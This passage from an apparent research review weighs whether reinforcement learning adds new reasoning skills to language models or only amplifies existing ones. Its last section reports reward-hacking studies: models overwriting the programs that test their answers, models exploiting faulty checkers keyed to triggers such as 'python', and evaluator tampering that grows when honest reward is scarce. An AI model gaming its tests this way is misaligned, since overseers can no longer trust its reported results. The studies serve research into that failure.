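Guessing is a bigger worry at these budgets than in Yue and colleagues' tests. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and 8,192 uniform guesses would include the right one 99.97% of the time. Models don't guess uniformly, but a model whose answers are more spread out will guess correctly more often, and Wu, Xuan and colleagues found that training concentrated final answers in every comparison they made. Some of the questions a model stopped solving after training may therefore be ones it had only guessed correctly before. Wu, Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that rare false acceptances can affect the results at large budgets.

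Qwen2.5-Math-7B was also trained on one dataset in two ways. Fine-tuning on worked solutions raised the share of MATH-500 problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts from 96.4% to 99.0%. Reinforcement learning with DAPO instead lowered it to 95.2%. On Minerva, the DAPO-trained model solved more problems than the fine-tuned one in a single attempt (40.8% against 36.0%) but fewer in 256 attempts (55.2% against 66.9%). Fine-tuning on outside solutions increased the number of problems the model could solve, while reinforcement learning on its own answers made it more reliable on a slightly smaller set than before.

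### The case that training creates skills

ProRL, the training recipe behind one of the models in that table, is the best-known counterexample to the amplification claim. It uses unusually long GRPO runs, with extra measures to keep the answers varied. Its developers argue that base models catch up only in subjects that pretraining covered well, and that reinforcement learning can expand a model's reasoning elsewhere. Four of them also worked on *The Invisible Leash*.

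The results partly support this. In mathematics, ProRL's starting model already solved 91% of the questions within the budget, which left little for training to add. Training added more in other subjects, where the starting model had solved a smaller share. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, training raised the score on one attempt from 12% to 96%. But the starting model reached 100% when it had 2,048 attempts, so training made the model reliably solve a puzzle that it could already solve occasionally.

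On three other puzzle types, ProRL kept its lead up to the largest number of attempts tried. On a leg-counting puzzle, it led with one attempt (28% against 4%) but trailed with 1,024 (30% against 40%). ProRL started from a model already fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces, so these comparisons measure what reinforcement learning adds after fine-tuning, not what it adds to a base model.

Better evidence for new skills comes from artificial tasks, where researchers know exactly what a model has seen. In *Primitives and Paths* (2026), Yuan and colleagues taught models single functions, $f$ and $g$, but withheld the combination $f(g(x))$. For example, if $g$ moves each letter one place along the alphabet and $f$ reverses a word, a model that can turn "cab" into "dbc" and "dbc" into "cbd" must still learn to do both in sequence. Reinforcement learning helped the models acquire the unseen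 combination and use it in new settings. Earlier training had taught them the separate functions but had given them no practice at combining them.

Other experiments narrow down when this works. *Select and Improve* (2026) used chains of arithmetic sub-problems over a finite field, where each result feeds into the next sub-problem. Reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five when fine-tuning had included some two-part chains, but yielded no improvement when it had included none, even though the model could solve each sub-problem. The paper describes its findings as "in tension" with those of Yuan and colleagues.

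*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports a related result on data-structure tasks. Models trained on the separate skills did not learn to combine them, whereas models trained on combined tasks learned both the skills and how to combine them.

Whether reinforcement learning does more than amplify what pretraining left seems to depend on how often the model happens to succeed. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) trained models to apply four string operations in a row. With reinforcement learning alone, accuracy was still below 3% after 80 million tokens. In another run, supervised training on combined examples raised accuracy to about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50%, using 40 million tokens in total.

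*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) reports that, in a small artificial world, the outcome of training depended on how many groups of attempts contained a success with the new action. When that number was near a threshold, training succeeded or failed largely by luck. On this account, reinforcement learning only amplifies what pretraining left when early successes are too rare, not because of a fixed limit on the method. Clay and colleagues' film quotation result fits this account, since models learned the line only if they sometimes produced it beforehand. However, the paper's formula, fitted to thirteen training recipes, failed to predict results for recipes with lower learning rates or models of a new size.

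Pass@k can also miss new combinations because it counts only whole problems. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) represented each solution to the Countdown number game as a tree showing the order of operations. A solution such as (8 − 2) × (3 + 1) is balanced, while ((8 − 2) × 3) + 1 is lopsided because each step uses the result of the one before. Models trained with reinforcement learning solved larger problems than they had trained on, as well as problems whose trees had new shapes. They learned the balanced shapes first and stayed weak on some lopsided ones.

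Some gains come from making rare successes common, without combining existing abilities in new ways. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) measured how well models recalled facts. Trained models clearly outperformed their base models with up to 64 attempts, but the gap narrowed as the number of attempts approached 256. The base model already contained the facts but could seldom retrieve them in one try, so the gain is still substantial for users.

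### Small models and short training runs

Most of the evidence for the amplification claim comes from models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Yue and colleagues' own GRPO runs used eight answers per problem and at most 450 steps, compared with 10,400 for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Raising the number of answers to 32 improved pass@128, but the base model still scored higher. Yue and colleagues leave open whether a model trained for longer could overtake its base model.

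*KARL* (2026) makes the strongest claim at a larger scale, that reinforcement learning taught GLM 4.5 Air things it did not know. The model was trained on knowledge tasks in which it acts as an agent. After three rounds, its best score in two attempts exceeded the starting model's best in sixteen.

That conclusion doesn't follow from such a small $k$. If the starting model solved a problem on 5% of attempts, it would have a 56% chance of solving it at least once in sixteen attempts. A trained model that solved it on 40% of attempts would have a 64% chance of solving it within two, even if it had learned nothing new. Yue and colleagues' trained models also led at small $k$. KARL would need hundreds of attempts per task to distinguish the two explanations, and these require a lot of compute when each attempt is a long agent run.

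*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* presents a different kind of counterexample, on a smaller model. It trains the Qwen3-4B base model with a new objective, MaxRL. The trained model solved three AIME 2025 problems that neither the base model nor a GRPO-trained version solved within a large fixed budget. Both of those models assigned low probability to its 15 correct solutions, the opposite of what Yue and colleagues found for answers from their trained model. Three problems is a very small sample, and because only MaxRL solved them, the other models were almost certain to assign the solutions low probability. But this result also suggests that limits measured with GRPO may not hold for other algorithms.

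No published study has yet compared a very large base model with its trained version at a large sampling budget, as the tests on small models do. Developers do use pass@k on larger base models. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) uses it because base models often make formatting errors, and reports that base models of 35 and 120 billion parameters solve hard problems when given enough attempts. If larger base models can already solve more problems, it may be harder to show that reinforcement learning created new abilities.

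### Faulty rewards and the model's starting habits

All of this concerns skill at solving problems, and the same reasoning may or may not apply to traits such as honesty. The closest evidence comes from studies of rewards that reinforce the wrong behavior. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of checkers that make mistakes and concludes that the harm depends less on how often a checker errs than on whether the model can find and reproduce whatever triggers the error.

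Egashira and colleagues tested this by planting faults in checkers for arithmetic tasks. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", single-attempt accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When the trigger was the opening "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The drop in accuracy tracked the trigger's frequency at the start of training multiplied by the extra reward it earned. Shao and colleagues also rewarded the word "python", but the reward had nothing to reinforce in models that never wrote code.

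GRPO also reinforces a cheat most strongly when honest success is rare. If one answer in a group of 16 cheats and earns a reward of 1 while all the others fail, its advantage is +3.87. If eight of the others are correct and also earn 1, the cheat's advantage drops to about +0.88. The survey describes a study by Wu and Tang in which models able to overwrite their own evaluator did so most readily when legitimate reward was scarce. In one of their runs, Phi-4-mini cheated in 99.9% of its answers and solved 1.2% of the problems.

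The best-known contrast between model families comes from Countdown-Code, a test environment by Khalifa and colleagues in which models can cheat by overwriting the program that tests their answers. The researchers first fine-tuned six models on reasoning traces, 1.2% of which contained this cheating. During reinforcement learning, two of the six, both Qwen models, began to cheat within 100 steps, and cheating peaked at 80 to 90% of answers. Llama 3.1 8B and the other three cheated little or not at all. In runs without the fine-tuning, two of eight models learned to cheat.

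Gupta and Joshi take the Llama result as a sign that a model's prior habits decide whether it finds an exploitable error. The claim is plausible, but this comparison is weak evidence for it. If two of the six models cheated and family made no difference, any given model would have a two-in-three chance of being among the four that didn't cheat.

Even a real difference would not show that Llama is more honest. Overwriting a test program takes some coding skill, and a model that never tries it is never rewarded for it. Llama 3.1 8B also isn't generally robust to bad rewards. In Lv and colleagues' experiments, its performance collapsed when 30% of the rewards were flipped at random, while Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with 40% flipped.

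Greater skill may also reduce cheating. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to work at a computer's command line and found that it did better after reinforcement learning if fine-tuning had first covered a diverse set of basic skills. The researchers think a model that can do the tasks has less need for shortcuts. This is consistent with how scarce rewards work, since shortcuts would make up a larger share of the rewarded attempts when a model rarely succeeds legitimately.

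These studies support the inference that, even if reinforcement learning only amplifies existing skills in mathematics, this is no reassurance about traits such as honesty. When a checker can pick the one good solution out of a thousand, a skill that a model rarely shows can still be very useful, so making it more frequent sounds like a modest change. Nobody selects the best of a thousand answers for honesty, so what matters is how often the model cheats. If it cheats once in 10,000 answers, a million answers contain about 100 cases, and if training raises the rate to 80%, they contain 800,000. Yet by pass@k, the model could already cheat and training added nothing.

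Extending these results to a base model's character is only an analogy. None of these studies measured whether a model that overwrites its tests also lies to users, or whether honest habits from pretraining survive training that rewards dishonesty. The cheating in Countdown-Code also came partly from fine-tuning on traces that contained it, so the experiment can't show what pretraining alone would produce. Of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, so it's hard to reliably compare base models from different developers in this respect.
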